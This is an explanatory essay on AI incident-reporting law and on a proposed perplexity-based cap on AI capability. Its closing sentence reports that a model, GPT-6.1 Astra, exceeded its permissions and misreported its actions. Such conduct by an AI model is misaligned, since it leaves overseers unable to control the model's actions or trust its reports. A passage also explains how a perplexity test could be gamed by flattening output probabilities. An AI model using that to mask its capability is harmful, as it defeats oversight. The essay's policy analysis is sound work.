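Seven of the ten incidents therefore led to some action. This isn't a detection rate, because nobody independent had decided beforehand which incidents deserved escalation. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results.

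Two of the successes are also less clear than they look. An incident normally had to reach severity level 4 out of 5 to be escalated. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, because the scale had no good description of distress or lost dignity. They escalated both by judging many small harms together. That is reasonable, but another assessor could follow the same criteria and rate both at level 3.

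The first question removed the ricin plot because authorities hadn't confirmed that AI played any part in it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to escalate, even for a weapon that could kill many people. The Tumbler Ridge case also failed the first question, because the researchers saw ChatGPT as a possible source of warning, not as a cause. The families' later filings describe a chatbot that answered questions about weapons. If the filings are accurate, the case should pass.

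### The wording that causes misses

Gomez and colleagues trace the likely failures of existing law to four features of its design.

The first problem is waiting for confirmed harm before requiring a report. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model or used it for help with a weapon, but it usually can't see what that person does next. For stolen weights, the researchers quote a definition from SB 53 that requires "death, bodily injury, or property damage". That definition comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, and the one that governs developers' reports is even narrower because it excludes property damage. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. The criticism applies more to the EU's Act than to its Code, which lists the theft of weights as reportable in itself.

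Another weakness is judging each event separately. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by what happens in "a single incident". At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but probably none of them would qualify as a catastrophe alone. By contrast, EU rules require banks to add together computer failures with the same cause.

Some thresholds are also hard to apply or very high. An engineer can't easily tell from a log whether a model has caused an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, but a breach that seriously harms 10,000 users could fall below both. The EU's rules for banks use several thresholds for less severe harm, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

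Finally, the laws are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. This problem has no clear start date, and the figure doesn't show how many of these people the chatbot harmed. Regulators would make emergency alerts meaningless if they treated it as a permanent emergency, but if they ignored it they would miss one of the largest possible harms.

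For such cases, the researchers propose setting tolerances, as banks already do for fraud. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and report when a rate rises abnormally. Suppose a company checks a random million users each week and normally finds 700 with signs of psychosis or mania. Chance alone would move that figure by about 26 cases in a typical week, so a limit of 800 would rarely cause a false alarm. If an update like the one to GPT-4o pushed the rate from 0.07% to 0.09%, the company would find about 900 cases and have to report the increase within a week or so, even if users liked the new model.

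A tolerance can also hide a problem. If the company compares each week only with the one before, a steady rise of 2% a week never looks abnormal, yet the rate nearly triples in a year. NASA came to accept damaged O-rings in much the same way. A fixed baseline prevents this drift, but somebody still has to decide whether the 500,000 people in that baseline were an acceptable number.

The proposal also depends on data that companies have and regulators mostly don't. Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reporting because developers see most dangers first and have the least reason to report them. But even full access to developers' data wouldn't reveal everything. AI companies' records would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered.

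Ten cases can't represent every kind of AI risk, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. A stronger study would have several independent teams assess the same incidents. It would also include some harmless events and count both misses and false alarms, because a rule that escalated everything would score perfectly if every case were harmful.

### A limit based on predicting text

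All these reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a way to slow development earlier. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure.

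Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable, because predicting a proof or a legal argument takes some grasp of the subject.

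The measure has several advantages as an escalation trigger. A developer can calculate it with little effort during training, before a model has tools or customers. Because it is a number, managers would have less room to argue about whether a model had exceeded a limit than Anthropic and METR had over the speed of AI research. A shared limit would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, if every leading developer accepted it and let others check compliance.

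Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is serious because developers now add many skills after a model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning can teach it to plan, use tools and finish long tasks without making it better at predicting an ordinary web page. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer. If developers responded to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, perplexity would become less informative just as they began to depend on it.

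A developer could cheat on a perplexity test by altering the model's output probabilities. For example, if a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 80%, its perplexity is 1.25. The developer could add a final step that spreads the probabilities more evenly, so that the correct word gets 50% but remains the first choice. Perplexity would rise to 2, and the model would appear much weaker, although it would still choose the same words. Inspectors could catch this by examining the model directly. They would also need to choose the test passages and keep them secret, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has memorised.

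California and New York already define a frontier model by a different number, 10^26 computing operations. New York's count includes reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity can miss. But it doesn't account for better training methods, which let developers build a more capable model with the same computing. A developer could use both numbers to decide when a model needs closer testing, but neither would be a good reason to skip that testing, because dangerous behaviour doesn't depend on ability alone. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions, faults that its perplexity would not have revealed.
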